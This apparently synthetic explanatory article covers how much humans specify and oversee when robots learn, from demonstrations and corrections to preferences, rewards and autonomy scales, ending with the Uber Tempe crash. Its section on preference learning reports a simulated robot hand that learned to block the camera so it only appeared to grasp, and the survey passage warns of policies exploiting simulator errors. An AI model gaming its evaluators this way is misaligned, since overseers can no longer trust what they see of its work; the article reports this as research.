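# Degrees of human supervision in machine learning and the autonomy of robots

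## What do supervision and autonomy mean for a machine that learns?

Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them under the control of a computer program. For most of the history of robotics, people have written those programs by hand, rule by rule. Almost every autonomous robot the public is likely to have come across outside a laboratory was programmed this way, according to the engineering site Wevolver. Developers coded each one for particular tasks in a narrow range of settings, and a step higher than that range allowed could make it fall.

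With machine learning, engineers instead supply examples, a score, or sometimes only a place to practise, and an algorithm works out the detailed behaviour. The engineers have less to write, but they may also know less about what the robot will do. People discussing this change use "supervision" for the part that humans keep and "autonomy" for what the machine seems to gain. Both words are ambiguous, which causes some of the disagreement over learning robots.

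### How a robot comes to have a policy

An imaginary household robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper has the job of clearing the table after dinner. It should carry plates, glasses and cutlery to the dishwasher and leave the candlestick alone. An engineer could try to write rules for this, such as finding the flat round objects, approaching from the side and closing the gripper to a set width. But if somebody leaves a phone on a plate or a glass half full, the engineer has to add another rule.

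The alternative is to let the robot learn its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, together called θ. If *o* is what the sensors register at a given moment and *a* is the movement that follows, then *a* = π_θ(*o*), where π is the policy. The numbers in θ start out arbitrary, so the arm moves aimlessly at first. Training adjusts θ and, if training succeeds, the arm puts the plates in the dishwasher.

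Engineers can give training a target by providing labels, which are right answers that people attach to examples, such as the word "plate" on a photograph of a plate or a recorded arm movement that counts as correct for a particular view of the table. Training compares what the policy produces with the label and shifts θ to shrink the difference. Engineers can also provide a reward function, a numerical score that training is meant to increase. For example, the table-clearing robot might earn one point for every dish that reaches the dishwasher and lose ten for every breakage. Nobody tells it how to hold a glass. It tries out movements, and training shifts θ towards those that led to higher totals. The reward function is short and leaves a lot out, including anything about phones.

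Some objective of this kind has to come from outside. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) point out in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that a robot with nothing to maximise would do nothing, and so would not learn.

A manufacturer may stop the training before the robot goes on sale. The policy is then frozen, so θ has the same values in every kitchen, and a robot that fumbles thin glasses will keep fumbling them. The robot's movements still vary with what its sensors register. Learning in operation means that θ keeps changing after the robot enters service. Two initially identical robots can then come to behave differently because one family owns heavy stoneware and the other owns crystal.

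### Supervising the learning and supervising the work

For a learning machine, "supervision" refers to two activities that happen at different times and act on different things.

Supervision of operation takes place during use. Somebody watches the robot, or is at least within reach, and can intervene directly, which means changing what the machine does while it operates, by command, correction, takeover or stop. In the notation above, direct intervention overrides *a* and leaves θ unchanged. In teleoperation, the extreme case, a person at a console controls the robot's movements throughout (Li 2019, *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*). But Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, observes that the operator of a drone needs a button, knob or joystick for each degree of freedom, or independent way in which the drone can move or vary. The operator cannot control a degree of freedom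 that has no control of its own, though the designer may still have programmed it down to the last detail.

Supervision of learning takes place before use or between uses. It works through indirect intervention, which means changing what a machine will do by altering its program, training data, reward, training conditions or built-in limits. These changes act on θ, on whatever shapes θ, or on a restriction around the policy, such as a cap on grip force. When a robot learns in operation, one act can be both a direct and an indirect intervention. If the owner pulls the arm away from the candlestick, the movement changes immediately, and if the robot stores the episode as training data, the pull also changes what it does later.

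Indirect control comes in degrees. A strongly supervised machine is one whose rules or learned responses humans specify in detail and can check and correct. A script is the limiting case, with nothing left to learn. A weakly supervised machine is one for which humans set only goals, feedback or surroundings, so that much of what it learns is left open. How much people specify has no bearing on whether anybody is watching, and so there are four combinations:

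| | Nobody watches it work | Someone watches and can step in |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly supervised machine** | A scripted welding arm behind a factory fence | A drone on a programmed route, with a pilot at the controls |
| **Weakly supervised machine** | The table-clearing robot, after training by reward, alone in the house | A warehouse robot that learns to pick up parcels, with remote staff on call |

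The welding arm is the case that most needs attention, because it looks so independent. It works all night with no one in the building. Direct intervention is absent, yet indirect control is complete, in that every movement the arm makes is one that an engineer wrote down. (A badly placed car door can still lead to a weld that nobody wanted.)

The warehouse robot is the reverse case. Plus One Robotics, which sells this combination of robots and remote helpers, says that it would rather deliver "95% autonomy now and learn the rest as we go" than wait for a system that needs no one. The figure is the company's own and appears to measure how seldom a person has to help. It doesn't measure how much people specified in training, and a robot of this type belongs in the lower row only to the extent that its makers leave the details of grasping to be learned. The table-clearing robot changes columns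 whenever its owner comes home and sits down in the kitchen, even if its policy stays the same.

Official definitions sometimes treat the two activities as one. Moniz (2013), in *Robots and humans as co-workers?*, quotes a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense according to which human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", while the software contains the designed limits on what people delegate to the computer. An operator can respond to something that nobody expected if he notices it in time, whereas a limit in the software is always in force but covers only what the designers thought of.

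No standard text seems to define "direct intervention" and "indirect intervention", or "strongly" and "weakly supervised machine", in these senses. These are working definitions, and readers can expect the older literature to use the words differently. For example, Boden's *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993) applies "direct" and "indirect" to a creature's response to its environment, not to human intervention. A response is direct when only the present state of the outside world determines it, and indirect when inner mechanisms that partly depend on the creature's past mediate it.

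The closest philosophical discussion is about whether artificial moral agents, machines that can make morally relevant decisions, originate their actions at all. A common objection is that the programmers make the decisions and the machine merely carries them out. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, answers with the example of a chess program that plays far better than its developers, who could not directly determine which move it will choose in a given position. She grants that this is a point about knowledge, since the software does determine the move. Her concession matters for indirect control, because programmers who cannot foresee individual moves can still change how the program values a bishop, and so change how it plays.

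Two technical terms are easily misunderstood. "Supervised learning" means learning from labels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that it takes considerable human input, but this input goes into preparing the training data, and nobody need watch the robot afterwards. "Weak supervision" refers only to training on weak labels, which are incomplete, inexact or inaccurate. For example, a label might say that there is a plate somewhere in a picture without showing where. VentureBeat's *Google's AI learns how to navigate environments from limited data* describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Google and Stanford used such data to steer a robot's exploration towards the relevant parts of its surroundings. A robot that learns from weak labels would still count as strongly supervised if people checked and corrected its responses one by one.

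### Autonomy for engineers and for philosophers

Engineers generally call a robot autonomous when it works without continuous human control. *Autonomy* (2007), a post on the blog Institutional Robotics, quotes the philosopher Pim Haselager's summary of how people in artificial intelligence use the word: autonomous agents cope with unpredictable events "without recourse to an outside designer, operator or controller". The post takes this definition to be about intervention while the robot is running, so earlier design work does not make the robot less autonomous. Misselhorn gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, which moves around the house without permanent supervision.

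Even engineers use the word "autonomous" inconsistently. A 2011 document from the US Department of Defense, also quoted by Moniz, distinguishes automatic systems, which follow a given path and correct for small disturbances, from autonomous systems, which direct themselves towards a goal. The 2012 report defines autonomy as a capability that makes an action "automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'", so its definition includes automatic systems. Moniz himself counts industrial robots as autonomous because they act without direct control. The welding arm is therefore autonomous by his definition but only automatic by the 2011 one. The table-clearing robot is autonomous even by the 2011 definition, because it has a goal and finds its own way there. *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* argues that the word as roboticists use it has no single concept behind it, and that other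 terms better express any distinction it makes.

Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean self-government. Hakli and Mäkelä trace the word to the Greek for "self" and "law" and cite Gerald Dworkin, who defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and either identify with them or change them in the light of higher values. They describe a soldier's son who grows up to be a mercenary, becomes uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and ends as a peace activist. The story is plausible for a man, and they consider whether it could be true of a robot by trying to imagine one that got bored with its factory job and took up mathematics.

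Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, calls the two sides of this contrast weak and strong autonomy. Weak autonomy is the ability to choose the means to goals that someone else has set. Strong autonomy is the ability to choose, assess and give up one's own goals. The definition includes assessing and giving up goals to capture Dworkin's kind of reflection. The table-clearing robot has weak autonomy if it can decide for itself whether to take the glasses before the plates, but it cannot decide that the table should stay as it is. Whether any sort of training could supply that ability is disputed.

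Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) see a danger in using the word "autonomy" for both humans and machines. Applied to humans, it is a normative term about what people ought to do and how others ought to treat them, while in engineering it describes how a device functions. Drawing normative conclusions from the engineering description derives an "ought" from an "is". People who hear a vacuum cleaner called autonomous may unknowingly start to think that it could be responsible for what it does.

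Some writers tie autonomy to how little of a machine's behaviour comes from its designers, an idea that appears in teaching materials on artificial intelligence. The widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) defines a rational agent as one that does the right thing. *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a set of study notes on their chapter, adds that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, likewise call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, and add that an autonomous agent "can always say 'no'". The ability to refuse does not follow from this definition, because a robot could learn every movement of its arm through its own practice and still have no way to refuse a task.

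Boden gives a more careful account, in which autonomy has degrees and several dimensions. One dimension is how far a creature's controlling mechanisms are self-generated rather than imposed from outside. She illustrates self-organisation with the Boids, simulated birds that follow three rules. Each bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average speed and direction of its neighbours, and moves towards the centre of the group. These rules produce a flock that parts around an obstacle and closes up again behind it, although none of them mentions a flock. One may reply that whoever wrote the rules can still change the flock by changing a rule, and so keeps indirect control over its emergent behaviour.

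Humphrys, in *Continuum of Autonomy*, ranks machines on a single line. The line starts with fixed programs that people design entirely by hand, followed by programs that learn from labelled examples, then those that learn from occasional rewards, then those that evolve with survival or death as the only feedback. It ends with a simulated universe whose laws of physics evolve. Humphrys holds that as autonomy rises along the line, humans have less work to do and are less able to analyse the result. Matthias (2004) adds that the makers of autonomous learning machines can in principle no longer predict what those machines will do.

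Work, analysis and foresight differ from control. Rewriting one line of a reward function takes a minute but may redirect everything the table-clearing robot learns. Still, the ranking suggests a general, testable claim that a robot becomes more autonomous as humans lose indirect control over it.

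## What do humans decide at each degree of supervision in learning?

When people specify less, how much indirect control they lose depends on what they still decide. Robot learning methods can be roughly ordered by how much people specify, from rules that an engineer writes out in full to goals that no person writes down. In every method except fully written rules, people determine part of the behaviour, and an algorithm determines the rest by adjusting the parameters θ to lower or raise a quantity called the training objective.

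The table-clearing robot can go down the whole ladder if its job is small enough to count. Suppose it has to carry one dish from the table to the dishwasher in 30 seconds. At ten actions a second, that makes 300 actions. (All the amounts for this robot are illustrative.)

### Rules and demonstrations

With hand-written rules, the engineer writes the function *a* = *f*(*o*) and picks any numbers in it, such as how far the gripper closes on a plate. The engineer therefore decides what the robot does in every situation the rules cover, and there is no training objective. Some machines that learn also use hand-written rules. In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) trained a program only to steer a car in a racing game, while a simple hand-written controller kept the speed at 50 kilometres an hour.

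Imitation learning replaces the rules with demonstrations. A person moves the arm through the job 200 times while a computer records what the sensors register and which action follows. In 100 minutes this produces 200 × 300 = 60,000 labelled actions. A learned policy usually gives each possible action a probability, written π_θ(*a* | *o*), and training searches for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(*a* | *o*)

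over all 60,000 recorded pairs. A recorded action to which the policy gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Minimising the sum therefore makes the demonstrator's actions probable in the situations where she performed them.

The demonstrator decides how the arm moves in the situations she encounters. Her recordings don't determine what it does elsewhere or what the movements are for. If the candlestick always stood on the right, a policy that avoids candlesticks and a policy that keeps left fit the recordings equally well. Her skill also limits the result, as Hilleli and El-Yaniv point out, and the labels become noisy if she keeps changing her strategy.

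### Why imitation drifts, and what corrections add

A robot's actions change what it senses next, so one error can lead to another. If the learned policy moves the gripper a centimetre further from the plate than the demonstrator ever did, the camera image will differ from everything in the recordings. The next action is then less reliable and may take the arm further from the demonstrated path. A program that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next.

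Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on the damage. Let T be the number of actions in the job and let each action cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. If J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π_E the expert, then

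J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε.

With T = 300 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 90 out of a possible 300, although the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time in situations the expert encounters. One factor of T is the number of opportunities to slip, which gives 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 expected slips. The other is the maximum number of actions a single slip can spoil, also 300. The bound describes a worst case and is somewhat loose even there. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence prediction example whose formula gives about 37 expected mistakes at these values.

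Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot first learns a policy from ordinary demonstrations. It then does the job using that policy and ends up in situations the expert never reached. The expert labels each of these with the action she would have taken. The robot adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains its policy on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Plain imitation minimises the average error over the situations the expert encountered, while DAgger aims to minimise it over the situations the robot's own actions lead to.

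For a policy whose error rate is ε in its own situations, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are recoverable, u stays small however long the job is. With u = 1 the extra cost is at most 0.3, against 90 for plain imitation, and with u = 5 it is at most 1.5. If the robot is a centimetre off, the expert needs a few actions to put things right. If it drops a glass, no later action helps, u can approach T, and the advantage of correction disappears.

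Comparing 90 with 0.3 slightly overstates the benefit of correction, because it assumes the same ε in both cases. The situations a learner gets into are more varied than the expert's and may be harder to get right. Correction also takes a lot of labour, since ten rounds of 20 attempts would need another 60,000 labels from the expert. DAgger therefore belongs among the more closely supervised methods.

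Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, changed this picture without refuting the bound. They asked how small the error becomes with a given number of demonstrations, and they counted over whole runs instead of single actions. Until the first action on which the policy and the expert differ, both have passed through the same situations. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance of ever differing is therefore the same whichever of the two controls the arm. Training with the logarithmic loss L(θ) above keeps that chance below a limit that depends on the number of demonstrations but not on the length of the run. Their result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

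J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose among, and R is the largest possible total cost. If every action can cost up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows with T, where the older analysis gave T². A job of 600 actions doubles it instead of quadrupling it. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more, and the imitator's shortfall then did not grow with the length of the run.

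The result requires that the policies the learner can choose from include the expert's own. Getting from T² to T also requires policies that share parameters across time steps, as most neural networks do. Under these conditions, no scheme of online correction does better in general. However, people rarely meet the requirement of acting the same way every time. Somebody clearing a table may take a glass by the rim on Monday and by the stem on Tuesday. Foster and colleagues show that for experts who vary like this, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, with or without correction, unless a condition similar to recoverability holds. They also think that correction probably helps in practice for reasons their theory is too coarse to capture. The case for corrections now depends less on the bound than on how well they work in practice.

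In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues describe a trial in which a teacher supervised a robot that was learning to support children in an educational game. The robot proposed each action, and the teacher could stop it or choose another before the robot carried it out. The robot could choose among 655 actions, using a 210-dimensional description of the situation. The teacher also pointed out which features of the situation she had based a choice on. Her mistakes went into the training data too, but she had a button for deleting them. After 25 sessions, about an hour and a half of teaching, the robot worked alone and chose its actions in similar proportions to those it had used under supervision. Senft and colleagues conclude that teachers should be able to control a learning robot, not only score it, because a teacher who can only score has to let each mistake happen.

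### Weak labels and preferences

Labelling 60,000 actions takes time, and there are several ways to manage with less labelling. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou divides weak labels into incomplete, inexact and inaccurate ones, and the table-clearing robot might have to learn from any of these.

Labels are incomplete when people label only part of the data. For example, 20 of the 200 recordings might include the arm's actions while the other 180 are plain video. A typical objective is L(θ) + λU(θ), where L measures the policy's error on the 20 labelled recordings, U penalises the policy for responding very differently to nearly identical images, and λ sets the weight of U relative to L. People still decide which actions are right in the labelled recordings, but how those decisions extend to the other recordings depends on which images the algorithm treats as alike.

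An inexact label applies to something larger than the thing to be learned. The owner might watch 200 attempts and mark each as a success or a failure, *y* = 1 or *y* = 0. One simple use of these marks is to imitate only the successful attempts:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ *y*ᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(*a*ᵢₜ | *o*ᵢₜ).

Here *i* runs over the attempts and *t* over the 300 actions in each. The owner has answered 200 yes-or-no questions instead of labelling 60,000 actions. She decides what counts as clearing a dish away, without anyone having to decide which actions brought it about. If the gripper knocked the candlestick in an attempt that otherwise succeeded, the robot is trained to imitate the knock too, unless she marked that attempt as a failure.

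If some labels are inaccurate and the error rate is known, training can allow for the errors by replacing the policy's probability *p* for a label with (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*/*k*, where *q* is the share of labels that somebody picked at random from *k* options. Someone has to estimate *q*, and the formula does not account for errors that follow a pattern.

A person who could neither demonstrate a task nor define success may still know which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention cleaning a table among the tasks for which it is hard to write a suitable reward function. In their method, people watch two clips of one to two seconds each and pick the better one, and from these choices a second neural network learns a reward function r̂. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips, the model predicts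 that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A clip whose total predicted reward r̂ is 1 point higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a clip 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts r̂ to minimise −Σ log P(preferred clip), while the policy learns to maximise r̂. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, in effect treating the comparisons as inaccurate labels.

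Their raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison and supplied 700 comparisons for each of a set of simulated robotics tasks. At four seconds each, 500 comparisons for the table-clearing robot would take about 33 minutes. They would provide at most 500 bits of information, since each answer selects one of two clips. The raters decide which behaviour looks better, but they do not decide how to produce it or anything the clips do not show.

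That last omission caused a well-known failure, which OpenAI described in its 2017 account of the preference work. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters saw a flat image and could not judge the distance, and r̂ reproduced their mistake. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

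Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stops the policy from exploiting weaknesses in r̂. This works when r̂ no longer matches the raters' judgments. It could not have helped with the hand, because the raters were wrong and would have kept preferring the same clips. A table-clearing robot that hides plates behind the open dishwasher door could win comparisons in the same way. Demonstrations avoid this particular error because a person who demonstrates a grasp has actually grasped the object.

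### Written rewards and goals that nobody writes

With a written reward function, people give up judging individual attempts. They write *r*(*o*, *a*) once, and reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a score, looks for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[Σₜ *r*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

the expected total over a run. (J now stands for reward to be raised, not cost to be lowered.) For the table-clearing robot, the whole of the human input might be the earlier scores of plus one for a delivered dish and minus ten for a breakage, along with a way for its sensors to detect each event.

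An engineer who chooses these two numbers also decides exactly how cautious the robot should be with glasses, even if she has never thought about it. If the robot breaks a certain kind of glass with probability *p*, an attempt to carry it scores (1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p* on average, and leaving it on the table scores nothing. The best policy therefore leaves behind any glass that it would break more than one time in eleven. Raising the penalty to 20 moves the limit to one in 21. The numbers apply more generally than 200 demonstrations could, since they cover dishes that no demonstrator touched. The engineer leaves open every movement that the score does not distinguish, including whether the arm swings over a guest's lap.

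People can go further and leave the goals to the machine. In one family of methods the algorithm draws a goal *g* from a distribution *p*(*g*), for example an image of how the table might look, and then practises reaching it. The objective is the expected reward averaged over the goals drawn,

J(θ) = E over *g* from *p*(*g*) of E[Σₜ *r*_g(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where *r*_g measures how close the robot has come to *g*, and *p*(*g*) shifts during training, often towards goals that the robot reaches some of the time. Other methods reward surprise. The robot predicts what its sensors will register next and earns more the further off the prediction is, so *r*ₜ = ‖ôₜ₊₁ − *o*ₜ₊₁‖², where ô is the prediction. A robot that learns this way at the dinner table could find out that plates slide and cups stack. It would also have a reason to drop glasses, since the way they shatter is hard to predict. Nobody has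 named a task, yet people have still written the rule that generates goals or measures surprise, and they have chosen the room. Whether goals that arise in this way are the robot's own is a philosophical question.

Evolutionary methods keep a population of policies, perhaps 100 versions of θ. They measure the fitness F(θ) of each, keep the best ten, and produce the next generation by adding small random changes, θ′ = θ + noise. If an engineer defines F as the number of dishes delivered minus ten times the number broken, evolution is only another way of searching for what the written reward already specifies, although Humphrys counts evolved programs as more autonomous than those that learn from rewards. The designer stops specifying the goal only when nobody writes F and survival depends on the surroundings instead. Even then, people supply the surroundings, the body and the rule for variation.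 The name of a learning method is therefore a poor guide to how much people specify, which depends on what they put into the objective and the surroundings.

### An early combination of two degrees

Engineers seldom use one degree alone, because each makes up for a weakness in another. The racing-game study by Hilleli and El-Yaniv is an early and unusually clear case. They combined demonstrations, which they called strong supervision, with good-or-bad ratings, which they called weak. (In the terms of machine learning these ratings are ordinary labels, attached to single screen images.)

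A person first drove for about two hours, which gave roughly 70,000 pairs of screen image and key press, and a network learned to imitate her. She had raced as fast as she could and ignored the lane markings. The researchers then wanted the program to drive only in the second lane from the right, which she had not demonstrated. About 30,000 new images, from an hour of driving, were labelled +1 if the car was in that lane and −1 if it was not. A reward network learned to predict these labels with 97% accuracy on images held back from training. The program then practised for 3.5 million frames, about four days of play, with that network's output as its only reward, and learned to keep to the lane.

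The ratings changed the goal, and the demonstrations reduced accidents early in practice. In the earliest phase, a program that started from random values of θ averaged 117 accidents per 15,000 frames, and one that started from the imitation policy averaged 67. Adding a network trained on a person's examples of safe and unsafe driving, which returned the steering to the imitation policy whenever the car got into danger, reduced the figure to 47. The advantage of starting from imitation later disappeared. In the last period compared, the random start had 41 accidents and the imitation start had 44.5. The version with the safety network had 23, so this built-in limit was still preventing accidents.

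Hilleli and El-Yaniv also report that the program outperformed the human's initial demonstration. However, they compared it with a network that had imitated a driver who ignored lanes, and they measured performance with the learned lane reward, so the result is weak evidence of driving skill in general. The task was also easy because there were no other cars on the road. To test how much depends on the ratings, they trained the reward network with only a fifth of the 30,000 labels. Its accuracy fell to 66%, and the program that practised with it learned to drive much less well.

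### What current robots learn from

A recent system for real robot arms uses the same ingredients. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed the model and reported all the figures for it below.

Training begins with imitation, using tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and types of robot. For each new task, people add demonstrations of that task. The robot then makes a batch of attempts by itself, and in some of them an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. Human raters judge every attempt, and their verdicts determine a reward that has the same form for every task. The robot loses 1 point for each time step and a large fixed number of points if it fails,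 with no further penalty if it succeeds. This reward specifies only that the robot should succeed quickly. People set the criteria for success, such as a shirt folded and stacked within 200 seconds.

A second network, the value function V, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. Comparing its predictions at two moments gives the advantage of an action, a measure of how much better things went than expected. If V predicts 200 remaining steps at one moment and 120 remaining steps 50 steps later, the robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is +30. The policy then trains on all the data by imitation, with an extra input that marks each action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the new attempts counted as positive.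 When the robot is deployed, the input is set to positive.

In effect, the robot imitates the better actions from its demonstrations and its own practice. Training uses ratings of whole attempts, which are inexact labels, to estimate labels for single actions. Corrections always count as positive because experts are assumed to correct well.

| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Reported gain from practice on the task |
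|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | About 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Successes per hour more than doubled, failure rate about halved |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Successes per hour more than doubled, failure rate about halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Successes per hour about doubled |

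These gains are over a policy that had already learned from demonstrations of the same task, so they measure what the attempts and corrections added. Amin and colleagues do not say how many demonstrations there were, so their share of the human input cannot be calculated. They also describe the 600 box-assembly trials inconsistently, as attempts without help in the main text and as demonstrations in the appendix. The shirt-folding result is the clearest evidence for practice alone because experts made no corrections, although people still judged each attempt and reset the scene between attempts. Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second.

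The final policy succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours. Corrections dealt with large mistakes and showed the robot solutions it would not have found by itself, but according to Amin and colleagues, even expert operators could not use them to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Drift and clumsiness therefore needed different kinds of supervision.

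In another test, the developers changed only the definition of success. They laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The new criterion fits into one sentence, but raters had to apply it more than a thousand times. The main text attributes the result to practice alone, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came without an expert's help.

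Other recent robots use other mixtures of supervision. Amin and colleagues mention that Zhang and colleagues (2024) used human preferences to improve picking and placing, with a model of the same general type. They also mention two groups that trained such models in 2025 by reinforcement learning, using a learned estimate of the time to completion, on tasks like moving a bowl and unfolding a mat. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), describes a pattern in which robots practise in batches, engineers retrain the policy between batches, and the new version goes through checks on the physical robot. The policy is frozen during each batch, so people regularly get a chance to reject a change before the robot uses it.

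Some of the practice can take place in a world model, a learned simulator of the robot's surroundings. *Physical AI* warns that a policy may exploit the simulator's errors, much as the simulated hand exploited the raters' poor view, and so receive an inflated estimate of its reward. The survey therefore treats world models as a supplement to physical measurement, not a substitute. It recommends that evaluations report, among other things, how often the robot recovers from failures, how often people intervene and how many safety incidents occur. The evaluation of π∗0.6 measures only success rate and successes per hour, so a buyer could learn how much coffee the robot makes but not how often someone has to step in.

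## How well can people supervise a robot while it works?

A buyer may know how often someone has to step in without knowing whether that person can do it well. The person may be tired, far away or busy with another robot. Engineers have several scales for how much they leave to this person, but one can learn less about control from the scales than one would expect from their names.

### What the scales of autonomy measure

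In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, calls their scale the most widely cited of its kind.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
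| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Deciding whether to follow it |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Waits briefly, then acts | Vetoing in that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, then reports on request | Requesting a report |
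| 9 | Acts, then reports if its program selects the event | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The scale's levels differ in who selects an action, who can stop it and what the robot tells the person about it. At level 5, the table-clearing robot would hold its gripper above a glass until the owner tapped "yes". At level 6, it would give her perhaps three seconds to object. A single level rarely fits a whole robot. *Autonomy* cites an objection by Miller and Parasuraman that such scales average over many subtasks and work better when applied to each subtask. For example, the robot might choose its route to the dishwasher at level 10 and handle the crystal at level 5.

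A coarser scale places the human in, on or out of the loop, which is the cycle of sensing, computing and acting. A person in the loop has to do something before the machine can act, as at level 5 and below. A person on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can override it or switch it off. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can do either. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which studied civilian robots for lessons about weapons, notes that one machine can have several loops. A robot's owner might be in the loop that decides when to clear the table but only on the loop that moves the arm.

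For cars, the usual scale is J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It classifies systems by who drives and who has to deal with a failure. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At Level 4 it can also bring the car to a safe stop without help, so nobody has to be ready to take over. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

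People disagree about how to apply this standard, though it is fairly precise. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that a driverless taxi could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds when it requests help from a remote assistant, because the standard allows a car to change levels during a journey. The taxi company Waymo maintains that its software does all the driving even then. A Level 2 driver has to look out for hazards, which Waymo's assistants don't do, so Koopman's label fits only if giving advice counts as part of the driving.

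All three scales describe only how a machine operates, so they don't record how it learned. A taxi could be at Level 4 whether its engineers wrote every rule or it learned by trial and error. Very simple machines can also rank high. The ICRC observes that existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple rules, and it discusses the landmine, which involves no learning and has no human in the loop.

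The ICRC points out that a supervisor can judge when to intervene only if she knows how the system will behave in the next few moments. She can predict what a scripted arm will do by reading its script, but with a weakly supervised machine she has to rely on what she has seen it do.

### What a useful intervention requires

According to the ICRC, an operator on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. Awareness requires both noticing a problem and understanding it. An operator may see an obstacle, for example, without realising that the robot is not going to avoid it.

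A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how these conditions depend on one another. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An automated system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

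| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classes her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back any response for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
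| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking and relied on the operator to act in a real emergency.

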